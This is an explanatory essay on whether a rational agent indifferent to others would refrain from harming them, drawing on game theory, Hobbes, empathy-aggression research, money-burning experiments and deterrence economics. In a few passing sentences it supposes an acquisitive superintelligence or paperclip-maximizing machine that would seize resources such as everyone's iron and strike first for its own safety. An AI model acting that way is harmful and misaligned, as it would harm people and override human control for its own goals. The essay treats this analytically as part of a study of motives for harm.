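# Would a rational agent that does not care about others refrain from harming them?

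## What is a rational agent that does not care about others?

A rational agent that does not care about others pursues its own ends effectively and gives no weight to anyone else's welfare. Most people refrain from harming others partly because they care what happens to them and partly because harm is risky, since the victim may hit back, the police may come, or customers may go elsewhere. To separate these motives, philosophers, economists and game theorists (who study choices whose results depend on what others choose) imagine an agent that has only the second. The question of whether such an agent would harm others applies to people, firms, governments and machines, such as the acquisitive superintelligence discussed in Thompson (2025).

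A rational agent that does not care about others is indifferent to them, so it would not go out of its way to help or hurt them. Harming someone here means making them worse off than they would have been if the agent had left them alone. By this definition, a passer-by who lets a stranger drown does no harm, even though letting the stranger drown is wrong according to nearly every moral theory. The narrower question is whether an indifferent agent would actively make someone worse off, for example by pushing the stranger into the water.

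### Rational does not mean selfish

The word "rational" carries less than it may seem to. On the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013), people are instrumentally rational insofar as they adopt suitable means to their ends. Economists work with much the same idea: a rational agent picks the action that best serves its own ends, given what it believes. Nothing follows about what the ends are. David Hume, the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, went as far as anyone in this direction when he wrote that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. (Many scholars read Hume as doubting that reason can judge actions at all, so the modern definition is not strictly his.)

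A rational agent can act on a false belief. Someone who wants a gin and tonic and pours petrol from a bottle they think is gin is mistaken about the bottle, but their choice still fits their aims and beliefs. Similarly, an agent that wrongly thinks its victim is helpless may rationally attack and then suffer for it, because the victim's power to retaliate can deter the agent only if the agent knows about it.

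Immanuel Kant and his followers think this notion of reason is too thin. For Kant, some requirements of reason apply whatever a person wants, so someone who harms others for profit can be irrational even if the profit serves their ends. Other philosophers think reasons depend on what is really valuable, so a madman who longs to start a nuclear war has no good reason to press the button, even though pressing it would achieve his goal. If either view is right, a fully rational agent that does not care about others may be a contradiction in terms. But an agent that is good at getting what it wants and does not care about anyone else is still possible, whether or not we call it rational, and we would still want to know what it would do.

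Such an agent also doesn't have to be selfish. Schmidtz (2008), in *Reasons for Altruism*, distinguishes preferences *of* oneself from preferences *regarding* oneself. Every agent acts on its own preferences, but only some of these are about its own welfare. The *Homo economicus* of economic theory comes from adding the assumption that all of them are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) compares a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades with one who pushes someone else onto it to save himself. Both do what they most want to do, but calling both selfish for that reason would make the word meaningless.

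An agent can also be selfless and still be indifferent to others. A zealot might be willing to die to keep a temple standing and not mind who else dies for it, and a machine's only aim might be to make as many paperclips as possible. Neither wants comfort or wealth for its own sake. But if people's welfare is not part of its aim, such an agent will treat a person who stands in the way as an obstacle and will consider only what it would lose by removing them.

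A mild form of this indifference is common in ordinary trade. The English economist Philip Wicksteed, in a passage that Liberty Fund reprints as *Philip Wicksteed on "non-tuism" in economic relations (1910)*, argued that business relations are characterized by "non-tuism", not egoism. Martin (2026) explains that the term amounts to "not-you-ism", meaning that I ignore the interests of the party I am dealing with but may be acting for anyone else. A buyer for a famine charity who beats a grain merchant down on price is non-tuistic toward the merchant but hardly selfish. The fully indifferent agent treats everybody's interests as the buyer treats the merchant's.

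Schmidtz also distinguishes concern, which is caring how people's lives go, from respect, which is accepting limits on what one may do to them. A person may be unmoved by other people's welfare and still find it out of the question to violate their rights. That person refrains on principle, so the harder question is whether an agent with neither concern nor respect would refrain. Such an agent recognizes only the limits that circumstances impose, such as time, money and the law. Schmidtz thinks a reflective human being has reason not to stay like that, because caring about others gives a person more to live for. He offers this argument only for "beings like us", and it has little force for an agent that cannot revise its ends or does not want more of them.

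### One scale for caring, indifference and malice

Suppose an agent's choice affects its own payoff and the payoff of one other party. Its attitude to that party then comes down to a single number, w, and it chooses so as to maximize:

own payoff + w × the other's payoff

An agent cares about another when the weight w it gives the other's payoff is positive, and at w = 1 it counts the other's gains and losses exactly like its own. At w = 0 it is indifferent, and when w is negative it is malicious and will give up something of its own to make the other worse off. An agent's own payoff is its success by its own standards, so it can be money, a standing temple or a pile of paperclips.

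The idea of giving weight to other people's happiness goes back at least to *Mathematical Psychics* (Edgeworth, 1881), which placed most people somewhere between "the frozen pole of egoism and the tropical expanse of utilitarianism". For such a person, a neighbour's happiness counts for a fraction of their own, and the fraction shrinks with social distance. So one person can have several weights, say 0.8 for a daughter, 0.1 for a colleague and 0 for someone on another continent.

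Levine (1998), in *Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments*, let the weight run from −1 to 1 and tried to find out how it varies across people. He calls a player with weight zero "selfish", which fits his experiments, where the payoff is the player's own money. Part of his evidence comes from the ultimatum game. One player demands a share of $10, and the other can accept and take the rest, or reject and leave both with nothing. An indifferent second player should accept any demand that leaves them something, but many people reject offers of 30% or more. If the weight w is fixed, accepting $3 while the other player gets $7 is worth 3 + 7w and rejecting is worth 0, so a player who rejects must be very spiteful, with w below −3/7, or about −0.43.

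That much spite also does not fit the rest of the data, because the first players, who come from the same population, would then have demanded considerably more than they did. Levine got a reasonable fit only after he let each player's weight depend partly on how kind or spiteful they believed the other player to be. A strictly indifferent agent also differs from most people in that its weight stays at zero however others behave, so it retaliates only when doing so serves its own goals.

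Adding up payoffs in this way requires a common scale for both parties, and Levine says the linear formula would not suit large stakes. It works well enough to show how the attitudes differ.

### The mill and the farm

A mill upstream of a farm saves 10 by dumping its waste in the river instead of carting it away. The dumping costs the farm 40. The farmer may retaliate, perhaps by suing or by wrecking the mill's sluice, which would cost the mill 30. For simplicity, we assume that retaliation does not compensate the farm for its loss, and we ignore what it costs the farmer.

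Suppose an owner gains 10 by dumping waste, a farm loses 40 as a result, and w is the weight the owner gives to the farm's loss. An owner with w = 0.3 values dumping at 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −2, and carts the waste away even if nobody would find out. An indifferent owner, with w = 0, values dumping at the full 10. If the chance of a penalty of 30 is p, the indifferent owner dumps unless p is above 1/3. A malicious owner with w = −0.1 enjoys the farm's loss, values dumping at 10 + 4 = 14, and stops only when p is above 14/30, or about 47%.

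Suppose instead that dumping costs the mill 1 more than carting. The indifferent owner won't dump, but the malicious owner still will, because dumping leaves that owner ahead by 3.

| Owner | w | Dumping saves 10: stops when p exceeds | Dumping costs 1: stops when p exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caring | 0.3 | never dumps | never dumps |
| Slightly caring | 0.1 | 20% | never dumps |
| Indifferent | 0 | 33% | never dumps |
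| Malicious | −0.1 | 47% | 10% |

Many real owners probably care a little about others. Concern alone stops them from dumping only when w is above 0.25. Below that, they also need some fear, but less than the indifferent owner does.

For the indifferent agent the general rule is short. It harms when

gain > cost of acting + (chance of an answer × what the answer costs the agent)

The last term also includes losses from nonviolent responses, such as the lost trade if the farmer stops buying flour from the mill. The chance of a response is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong.

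This rule does not include the victim's loss. Whether the farm would lose 40 or 4,000, the indifferent owner's threshold would stay at one chance in three, unless a bigger loss made the farmer more likely to respond or made the response harsher. Indifference is worrying mainly because nothing in the agent's own aims keeps the harm in proportion to the gain. Here the owner causes a loss of 40 to save 10. A malicious owner counts the victim's loss as a benefit. If the farm stood to lose 400, the malicious owner would value dumping at 10 + 40 = 50, so even a certain penalty of 30 would not be enough to deter it.

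In the example, the indifferent owner harms the farm as a side effect. Philosophers often illustrate side effects with a dentist who knows that pulling a tooth will hurt but does not intend the pain, and the extraction would go just as well without it. A clean method removes side effects if it is cheap enough. If carting cost no more than dumping, the indifferent owner would have no reason to dump.

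That fix fails when harm is a means. Suppose the owner wants the farmer's land and fouls the river so that the farmer will sell cheaply. Now the plan works only if the farm suffers, and better carts would change nothing. A mugger's threats are of this kind, and so is the push that sends another man onto the grenade. None of it requires malice. Only the malicious agent harms as an end, with no further purpose, and an observer who sees a single cruel act may be unable to tell which kind of agent committed it. (Whether people who lack compassion do in fact behave more aggressively is a matter for evidence, and the sums above do not settle it.)

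### When both sides can gain by harm

The farm cannot profit by polluting the mill. But in many situations each party can gain by harming the other, and the standard model for these is the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story about prisoners, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*.

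The lecture notes *Consequentialism in General*, from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, give a version of the prisoner's dilemma with prison terms. The police hold two suspects in separate cells. If both stay silent, each serves 1 year. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other serves 10 years. If both confess, each serves 5. A suspect who is indifferent to the other does better by confessing in either case, serving 0 years instead of 1 if the other stays silent and 5 instead of 10 if the other confesses. Two indifferent suspects therefore both confess and serve 5 years each, although each would have served only 1 if both had stayed silent.

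Concern for the other suspect can change the best choice. With w = 0.3, if the other stays silent, silence is worth −1 − 0.3 = −1.3 and confessing is worth −3, because the other's 10 years now count at 0.3 each, so silence is better. But if the other confesses, silence is worth −10 and confessing −6.5. Moderate concern therefore makes silence the best choice only for someone who expects the other to stay silent too. With these prison terms, any w between 1/9 and 1 has that effect.

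Unselfish agents can face the same dilemma if they have different goals. The same notes describe two companies that fish for shrimp in the same waters. If both limit their catch, each makes 15. If only one overfishes, it makes 25 and the other makes 1. If both overfish, each makes 2. Suppose the companies belonged to two charities, one devoted to orphans and the other to cathedrals, each indifferent to the other's cause. The payoffs would still lead both to overfish. If a single charity owned both companies, the problem would disappear.

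The notes' remedy is an enforcer, and we can use the harm rule to work out how large its fines must be. A company that breaks an agreement to limit fishing gains at most 25 − 15 = 10. A fine above 10 is enough if the enforcer always catches the cheat. If it catches the cheat half the time, the fine has to exceed 20.

### Patience

In these one-shot games, the players meet once and their actions don't affect anything later. When the same parties deal with each other repeatedly, a gain today can lead to a loss later, so it matters how much an agent values the future. Economists measure this with the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of a gain of 1 received one period from now. For an agent with a yearly discount factor of 0.9, a payment of 10 is worth 9 today if it arrives in one year and 8.1 if it arrives in two. A patient agent has a discount factor close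 to 1.

Delay weakens a penalty in the same way. Suppose the farmer's response would reach the mill a year after the dumping, perhaps because courts are slow. With a discount factor of 0.9, the owner counts the cost of 30 as 27, and the chance of a response must exceed 37%, up from 33%, to stop the dumping. With a factor of 0.5, the cost shrinks to 15 and the chance must exceed 67%. With a factor of 0.3, the cost shrinks to 9, less than the 10 the mill saves, so the owner dumps even when the response is certain.

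## Does lack of compassion lead to aggression?

An agent without compassion lacks one reason to refrain from harming others, but that does not give it a reason to harm them. Hatred, envy and the wish for revenge lead people to hurt someone even when they end up worse off themselves. Each consists at least partly in wanting another person to be worse off, so an agent that is indifferent to others' welfare has none of them.

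How aggressive such an agent would be therefore depends on how often it would benefit from harming others. That may be often, and because the agent gives no weight to the victim's loss, it would do great harm even for a small gain.

Psychologists usually define aggression as behaviour meant to hurt someone who wants to avoid being hurt. The mill's dumping does not count, because the owner would be just as happy if the waste did no damage. Most studies of people measure threats, blows, insults and crimes, so they could easily miss much of the harm that indifference causes.

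### Three causes of quarrel

The classic account of why people attack one another comes from the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes. In *Leviathan* (1651), he asked how people would behave without a government and named three causes of quarrel. Competition leads people to attack for gain, "diffidence" (distrust) for safety, and glory for reputation.

People can compete violently without ill will. When two people want something that they cannot both have, Hobbes wrote, they become enemies, and each tries to destroy or subdue the other. Someone who plants a field or builds a house can expect others who want the land to join forces and take it, along with the crop and perhaps the owner's life or liberty. An indifferent agent has the same motive, though how much it competes depends on its goals. A zealot who wants only to keep one temple standing may have no quarrel with anyone who stays away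 from it, while a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible has a reason to take everyone's iron.

Diffidence leads to attack less directly. Anyone could be a target, so in Hobbes's view the surest protection is "anticipation", which means overpowering others by force or trickery until nobody is strong enough to be a danger. He thought a few people could set this off by enjoying conquest and pursuing it further than their safety requires. Others who would gladly live within modest bounds must then expand too in order to survive. This fear does not depend on how an agent feels about others. It affects any agent that has to survive to get what it wants, including the selfless zealot, who must stay alive to guard the temple.

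An indifferent agent has little reason to fight for glory. Hobbes thought that people want others to value them as highly as they value themselves, and that they will fight over "a word, a smile, a different opinion". An indifferent agent has no reason to mind such slights unless it wants admiration for its own sake. But Hobbes also observed that "reputation of power is power", because people who need protection attach themselves to whoever seems strong. A gang leader who lets an insult pass may lose followers. Unlike a proud gang leader, who avenges every insult, an indifferent one will therefore avenge only those that others have heard.

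Hobbes thought people would make peace because they fear death, want a comfortable life and hope to get one by working. He mentioned in passing that people sometimes give gifts to relieve the pain of compassion, but he did not use compassion to explain either war or peace.

### Striking first

Psychologists have studied anticipation with a laboratory game. *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression* (Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi, 2017) describes the original version, which the same researchers introduced in 2013. Two strangers sit at separate computers, each with 1,500 yen and a button. Whoever presses first pays 100 yen, and the other player loses 1,000 yen and cannot retaliate. If neither presses within a minute, both keep their 1,500 yen.

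An indifferent player never presses if the other player has no working button, since pressing costs 100 yen and brings nothing. If both buttons work, the choice depends on the chance q that the other player will press. Suppose that when both press, each is equally likely to be first. Then

waiting is worth 1,500 − 1,000q

pressing is worth 1,400 − 450q

and pressing is better when q is above 100/550, or about 18%.

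When only one player had a working button, 1 of 26 participants pressed it, compared with almost half when both players had one. At that rate, an indifferent player who knew how people behave would have pressed too, purely for safety. In 2017 Mifune and colleagues lowered the starting sum to 1,000 yen and the damage to 500. This raised the threshold for attacking, so that an indifferent player would press only if the opponent's chance of pressing was above one in three. Only 19.3% of their 176 students pressed, so a player who knew that rate and was just as indifferent to the opponent would not have pressed.

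*The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making* (Jeon and Mago, 2026), a review of experiments on destructive behaviour, describes a longer game by Abbink and de Haan that gave a starker result. Pairs of players earned money over many rounds, and a player could pay to "deactivate" the other, wiping out their savings and their ability to respond. Nobody did this when only one player had the option, but when both had it, the destruction rate was 77.8%, with most of the destruction in the first round. Pairs that got through the first round unharmed seem to have learned to trust each other, and attacked much less afterwards.

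*The Emotional Mechanisms of Interpersonal Preemptive Behavior* reports less clear-cut evidence. In its experiment, 32% of players attacked even though the other player could not attack them, compared with 57% when the threat was mutual. Some of that 32% must have had a motive other than fear. When the researchers added a second button that let players protect themselves, attacks fell to 17% among safe players and 13% among threatened ones, and 46% of the threatened players chose protection. An indifferent agent would also choose protection over attack if protection cost less, because it strikes first only to keep itself safe.

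### What a correlation of −0.11 means

People differ in how compassionate they are, so we can check whether less compassionate people are more aggressive. Psychologists usually measure empathy. They distinguish affective empathy, which is feeling with or for another person, from cognitive empathy, which is understanding what that person thinks and feels. Affective empathy is closer to the weight w that an agent gives to others.

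In the best-known review, *The (non)relation between empathy and aggression* (2014), Vachon, Lynam and Johnson pooled 106 results from studies of adults, including students and criminals, and found a correlation of −0.11 between empathy and aggression. The correlation was −0.20 for verbal aggression, −0.12 for physical aggression and −0.09 for sexual aggression. They called this surprisingly weak, given that many treatment programmes for aggressive offenders try to build empathy.

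A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and its square gives the share of the variation in one thing that goes with variation in the other. For −0.11 that share is about 1%. If both traits follow a bell curve, the less empathic of two randomly chosen adults will be the more aggressive one about 53.5% of the time, slightly more often than the 50% expected by chance.

*Predicting youth aggression with empathy and callous unemotional traits* (Ritchie, Neufeld and colleagues, 2022) is a similar review of 192 results for children and adolescents. The correlation between empathy and aggression ranged from −0.06 to −0.26, depending on the kind of empathy and aggression. Callous-unemotional traits, a broader measure that covers shallow feelings and a lack of guilt as well as a lack of concern, correlated with aggression at 0.30 to 0.37.

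Difficulty managing one's own emotions predicts aggression about as well as callousness does. *Emotion Regulation and Aggression* (Smith, Jones and colleagues, 2025) combined 171 studies with 252,605 participants. Aggression correlated at 0.25 with difficulty regulating emotions and at 0.33 with bad ways of handling them. The table converts all these figures into guesses about two people, using the same bell-curve assumption.

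| Trait | Correlation with aggression | How often the person with more of the trait is the more aggressive of two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low empathy, adults (Vachon and colleagues) | 0.11 | 54% |
| Low empathy, adults, verbal aggression only (Vachon and colleagues) | 0.20 | 56% |
| Low empathy, young people (Ritchie and colleagues) | 0.06 to 0.26 | 52% to 58% |
| Callous-unemotional traits, young people (Ritchie and colleagues) | 0.30 to 0.37 | 60% to 62% |
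| Difficulty regulating emotions (Smith and colleagues) | 0.25 | 58% |
| Bad ways of handling emotions (Smith and colleagues) | 0.33 | 61% |

A rational agent does not have the kind of difficulty that Smith and colleagues measured. It does not lose control when angry, or lash out when that would defeat its purposes. It therefore lacks a trait that is more strongly associated with aggression than low empathy is.

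Studies of crime have similar results. *The relation between empathy and offending* (van Langen et al., 2014) compared offenders with non-offenders across 38 studies and 6,631 people. Offenders scored 0.19 standard deviations lower on affective empathy, so a randomly chosen offender would score lower than a randomly chosen non-offender about 55% of the time. The gap in cognitive empathy was larger, at 0.43 standard deviations, so the offender would score lower about 62% of the time.

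This difference matters because an indifferent agent need not have poor cognitive empathy. Someone who lacks this skill misreads other people, takes offence where none was meant and misjudges how they will react. An agent that pursues its ends well has good reason to understand others, if only to predict them. Only the smaller part of the gap reflects a lack of concern.

Other factors may explain the link between low empathy and aggression. In *Empathy and Offending*, Jolliffe and Farrington (2004) reviewed 35 studies and also found that offenders had less empathy than non-offenders, with a larger gap in cognitive empathy than in affective empathy. But the differences disappeared when they controlled for socioeconomic status. Controlling for intelligence removed the gap in studies of sex offenders and reduced it in studies of mixed groups of offenders.

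### Why the link could be stronger than it looks

Nearly all of this research relies on questionnaires, and people may not know or admit how little they care. A callous person can easily tick "I am often touched by things I see". Vachon and colleagues also pointed out that the field depends on a small number of such measures. Random measurement error makes correlations look weaker than they are, so the true figure is probably somewhat larger than 0.11.

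Gantiva, Cendales and colleagues (2021), in *Is There Really a Relationship Between Empathy and Aggression?*, tried to get around the problem by measuring physical responses. They showed pictures with social content to 30 aggressive and 30 nonaggressive people and recorded their heart rate, sweat response, and the activity of their frowning and smiling muscles. The groups did not differ significantly on any of these measures. The only difference was that the aggressive group scored lower on a questionnaire measuring cognitive empathy. These results don't support the idea that better measures would reveal a strong link, but an experiment with 30 people per group will often miss differences smaller than about 0.7 standard deviations.

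More fundamentally, the weak correlation is limited evidence because the people in these studies have reasons besides compassion to behave. They live among neighbours who hit back and police who make arrests. The mill example can show how much this matters. Suppose many mills have the same savings, losses and penalty, and their owners' weights are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5.

If nobody ever responds to dumping, the half of owners with weights below 0.25 dump, and the correlation between concern and dumping is −0.87. If the chance of a response is 30%, only the 5% with weights below 0.025 dump, and the correlation shrinks to −0.38. If the chance is above one in three, nobody dumps, so there is no correlation. The owners' concern for the farms is the same in all three cases, but whether it affects what they do depends on the chance of a response.

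So the low figures are good evidence that lack of empathy does little by itself to produce aggression among people who face ordinary penalties, but poor evidence about what the same people would do without those penalties. Most people in the samples also presumably care about others to some degree, and the difference between a little concern and none could matter more than differences between moderate levels.

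### Callous but not impulsive

Psychopaths are the closest thing to indifferent agents in the psychological literature, and violent psychopaths are an obvious reason to think that indifference is dangerous. But psychopathy involves more than indifference. Burghart and Mier (2022), in *No feelings for me, no feelings for you*, explain that the standard assessment, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, covers four groups of traits: affective traits, including lack of empathy and remorse; interpersonal traits, including habitual lying and a grandiose sense of self-worth; an impulsive, thrill-seeking lifestyle; and antisocial conduct such as delinquency.

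Only the affective traits have much to do with indifference to others. The link between psychopathy and crime is partly circular because a criminal past raises a person's score on the antisocial traits. An impulsive person acts like an agent with a very low discount factor, for whom a penalty next year matters little. Burghart and Mier mention early laboratory studies in which people with psychopathy showed little fear. A violent offender with all these traits may ignore a threat that would deter a patient, clear-headed agent, even one who did not care about the victim.

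Psychopathy scores correlate only modestly with empathy. Burghart and Mier reviewed 72 articles and found a correlation of −0.31 between psychopathy and empathy, and −0.29 between psychopathy and empathic concern, the questionnaire scale closest to compassion. On these measures, differences in concern for others account for less than a tenth of the variation in psychopathy.

To learn about indifference, we need studies that separate callousness from impulsiveness and planned aggression from angry aggression. Camara, Sel and colleagues (2025) did both in *Direct and indirect effects of interpersonal callousness on aggression*. In the first of their two studies, 109 young adults, mostly students, completed self-report questionnaires. The researchers used the callous and manipulative half of a psychopathy scale as their predictor and the impulsive and antisocial half as an outcome. They also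 distinguished "proactive" aggression, which is planned to achieve a goal, from "reactive" aggression, which responds to provocation. Proactive items included having yelled at others to make them do things.

Callousness correlated with measures of aggression at 0.48 to 0.64, much more strongly than in the large reviews. Low affective empathy statistically accounted for part of the link between callousness and proactive aggression. People who were worse at taking another's perspective, a cognitive skill, reported more reactive and physical aggression. The second study replicated the main results and found that low affective empathy mattered more among people who readily made excuses for immoral acts.

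Research on adolescents has found a similar pattern. *Distinct profiles of reactive and proactive aggression in adolescents* covers young people in institutions and in the community. Those with less affective or cognitive empathy showed more proactive, or planned, aggression, but empathy was not significantly linked to reactive aggression. Thomson, James and colleagues (2026), in *Callous‐Unemotional Traits and Aggression*, start from the connection between callousness and planned aggression. They assessed 148 adolescents with conduct disorder, a diagnosis for persistent and serious misbehaviour, twice over six months to see whether parents' warmth or hostility alters that connection.

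Callous people use aggression to get things, the motive Hobbes called competition, but low empathy explains much less about who loses their temper. This is roughly what one would expect if lack of concern for others removes a restraint on aggression.

But the large correlations that Camara and colleagues found should be treated with caution. The sample was small, and participants reported both their own callousness and their own aggression in the same sitting. The callousness scale also measures more than indifference. Scores on it correlated with both a lack of fellow feeling and enjoyment of other people's pain, which the researchers measured with items such as finding it funny to see people humiliated. In the terms used here, some of the callous participants have a weight near zero and others have a negative weight, and only a negative weight is in itself a motive for harm.

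### Paying to make others poorer

Experiments with money allow a more direct test, because an indifferent player's choice is easy to work out. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, ran one with 116 people, mainly at Warwick University in 1998. Players sat in groups of four behind screens and made a series of bets. Two of the four received larger stakes and a gift because their surnames came first in the alphabet. Everyone could then pay to "eliminate" other players' money, at a price between 2% and 25% of the amount destroyed. Nobody could gain money by doing so, the choices were anonymous, and the game ended after this stage.

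Neither an indifferent player nor a caring one would burn money in this game. Yet 62.5% of the players in the 1998 sessions burned other people's money, and the average player lost almost half their earnings this way. Some may have misunderstood the rules, but 58% burned money even when the experimenters explained the rules aloud and left out anyone who still seemed confused. Zizzo and Oswald had expected people to stop burning when it cost them 25% of the amount they destroyed. That price reduced the amounts burned, but the share of people who burned did not depend on the price.

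A player with a fixed weight w would burn at a price of 25% only if w were below −0.25. But as in Levine's data, a fixed dislike of others does not explain everything. Players without the gift burned gift money much more than money won by betting, which suggests that many of them were objecting to an unfair advantage. Players with the gift expected others to burn their money and burned in return. One wrote afterwards that he "fried them first" because he knew the others would fry him.

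Burning others' money did not protect his own, though, because all the players chose at the same time. In the strike game, by contrast, an early attack disarms the opponent. An indifferent player strikes out of fear when that makes it safer, but it has no reason to retaliate when that achieves nothing. In *Fear the Evil Eye*, Zizzo removed much of the motive to retaliate by carrying out the decisions of only one player, chosen at random after everyone had decided. Almost half the players still burned money, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

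Abbink and Sadrieh (2009), in *The pleasure of being nasty*, also removed unfairness from the game. In their "joy-of-destruction" game, two players receive equal amounts on average, and each decides how much of the other's money to destroy, at no cost to themselves. When the victim could tell who was responsible, players destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions, by Jeon and Mago's account. When some money also vanished at random, so that players could pass off the destruction as bad luck, they did so in almost 40%.

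When destroying another player's money is free, doing so doesn't clearly show malice, because an indifferent player (w = 0) neither gains nor loses by it. Such a player might destroy out of boredom, and Jeon and Mago cite a study by Müller and colleagues in which giving people something else to do significantly reduced destruction. Charging for destruction removes the ambiguity, because an indifferent player would then lose by it. Abbink and Herrmann charged players one unit for every five they destroyed in a game played once, and about a quarter still destroyed money when it could be put down to chance. For this to be worthwhile to them, w would have to be below −0.2.

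| Experiment | Price of destroying 1 | Could the victim destroy too? | How often people destroyed | An indifferent player |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zizzo and Oswald | 0.02 to 0.25 | yes | 62.5% of players | never destroys |
| Zizzo | varied | only one player's choice counted | almost 50% of players | never destroys |
| Abbink and Herrmann, hidden | 0.2 | yes | 25.8% of players | never destroys |
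| Abbink and Sadrieh, open | free | yes | 8.5% of decisions | has no preference |
| Abbink and Sadrieh, hidden | free | yes | almost 40% of decisions | has no preference |
| Chowdhury and colleagues | free | no | 11% of players | has no preference |

Jeon and Mago describe a study by Chowdhury and colleagues that used an online game in which one player could destroy and the victim was passive. The 11% who chose to destroy are one of the better estimates of how many people do so without fear or grievance, but since destruction was free, they may include some who did not care either way.

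Across a wider set of games, people destroyed others' money in about 30% of the decisions where they could, and removed about 20% of the maximum possible amount. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) calculated these figures from 95 studies with 24,086 participants, leaving out any behaviour that a purely self-interested player would choose. The rate depended heavily on the game. It was 60% in "vendetta" games, where players take turns to steal from each other at a loss, and 14% in cooperation games that ended in rounds of punishment. In the money-burning and joy-of-destruction games, people destroyed money less often when it cost them something.

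Karakostas and colleagues concede that someone who has only one choice to make in an experiment may destroy another's income just to be doing something. The sums are also small, so these experiments don't establish that a third of humanity is malicious. Some of the people who destroy are also generous. Jeon and Mago report an experiment with Namibian herders in which 16% of those who destroyed another's income had given more than the typical player to a common fund.

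Still, in all the games where doing damage had a price, an indifferent player would have done less of it than the average participant. Ordinary people care about others more than an indifferent agent does, but they also resent and envy them more. Replacing them with indifferent agents would remove the harm caused by spite but add whatever harm their concern had prevented. Which effect is larger depends on the situation. Spite was most likely to be the larger factor in these experiments, because the designers made sure that nobody could profit from doing damage.

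### Harm done out of concern

Caring about one person can be a reason to harm another. Suppose a parent gives weight 0.8 to a daughter's welfare and 0.1 to that of her rival in a competition. Sabotaging the rival would benefit the daughter by 10 and harm the rival by 40. The sabotage is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 4 to the parent, who would therefore do it if the risk were small enough. A parent who cared about neither child would value it at zero and take no risk for it. The psychologist Michael Poulin gave similar examples in the University at Buffalo's *Can love make us mean?* (2014), including soldiers who fight more to protect a comrade than to defeat an enemy.

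He and Anneke Buffone tried to demonstrate the effect in the laboratory in *Empathy, Target Distress, and Neurohormone Genes Interact to Predict Aggression for Others* (2014). In the main experiment, 162 students read a note from a stranger who was short of money. In some versions the writer was worried about this, and in others they were not. Half the students were told to imagine the writer's feelings, and half to stay objective. The writer was about to compete against another stranger for $20 in a maths test, and the students chose how much painfully hot sauce the competitor would have to consume.

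*Can empathy foster baseless aggression?* (Farsides, 2015) reports the average amounts of sauce assigned, on a scale from 1 (no sauce) to 7 (three teaspoons). When the writer was worried, students who imagined the writer's feelings assigned 4.70 and objective readers assigned 3.57. Buffone and Poulin concluded that empathy had led students to hurt someone who had done nothing wrong. They also reported that the effect varied with genes for receptors of the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin.

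Farsides was not persuaded, with good reason. When the writer was not worried, objective readers assigned 4.64, almost as much as the supposedly aggressive group. The unusual figure is therefore the low amount that objective readers assigned to a worried writer, and staying objective may have reduced it. Nobody checked whether the instructions had changed how much empathy the students felt. The students also knew that the study was supposed to be about pain and performance, so those who gave some sauce were just doing as the experimenters asked.

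An earlier part of the study, in which 69 students recalled a conflict involving someone close to them, provides even weaker evidence. It counted calling for help as aggression, and where the other person had suffered badly, the link between empathy and aggression was not statistically significant. The parent's arithmetic does not depend on these results, but the experiment shows little about how often people act on it. Farsides also suggests that students who gave more sauce may only have wanted to help the writer win. The competitor's pain would then be a means to an end, as it is when an indifferent agent hurts someone for money, except that here somebody else would get the money.

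## When does the threat of retaliation deter harm?

An indifferent agent that could gain by harming someone has only other people's response to fear. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) builds an economic theory of crime on this idea. In Becker's theory, a person commits a crime if he expects to gain more from it than from using the same time and resources elsewhere. On this account, criminals need not have unusual motives, but they differ from other people in what they stand to gain and lose.

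The simplest case is a risk-neutral agent, which cares only about the average outcome. It treats a 10% chance of losing 300 as equivalent to a certain loss of 30 (0.1 × 300). The mill owner saves 10 by dumping waste. If he is risk-neutral, a penalty of 30 deters him only when his chance of incurring it is above one in three. Raising the penalty to 300 lowers that threshold to one in thirty.

This makes deterrence look cheap, because catching people requires police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker worked out that if offenders are risk-neutral, a state saves money by catching fewer of them and punishing those it catches more harshly. He thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to combine severe punishments with a low chance of conviction. The method stops working once the punishment exceeds what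 the offender has to lose, since a mill worth 100 cannot lose 300.

Most people are not risk-neutral. Suppose an owner has 400 and dislikes risk, so that having x gives a satisfaction of √x. A 10% chance of losing 300 leaves an expected satisfaction of 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 10 = 19, the same as having 361 for certain, so the risk is as bad as a certain loss of 39. For an owner who enjoys risk, with a satisfaction of x², the same risk is only as bad as a certain loss of about 19. Large, unlikely penalties therefore deter cautious agents more than agents who enjoy risk. Judges had long said that making punishment more certain deters more than making it more severe, and Becker concluded that if they were right, offenders on balance must like risk.

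### What deters people in practice

Later research mostly supports the judges. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes that the chance of arrest deters crime more effectively than the severity of the punishment. The best studies of severity look at sudden jumps in the penalty. In Florida, people who turn 18 move from juvenile courts to much harsher adult ones, yet Lee and McCrary found almost no drop in offending at that birthday. Hjalmarsson, using a national survey, found that young American men who came of age raised their estimate of the chance of jail for car theft by 5.2 percentage points, but she found no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. In Richmond, Virginia, prosecutors began sending felons who used guns to federal courts, where sentences were far longer. Raphael and Ludwig compared the city's gun homicides with those of cities that had followed similar trends and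 found no effect.

Severity did matter somewhat in California, where a "three strikes" law imposed 25 years or more in prison for a third serious conviction. Helland and Tabarrok compared people who had two strikes with people who had one and had been tried for a second but convicted of a lesser offense. The arrest rate was about 20% lower among those with two strikes. Nagin calls this a moderate effect, and the long prison terms probably cost far more than preventing those crimes was worth.

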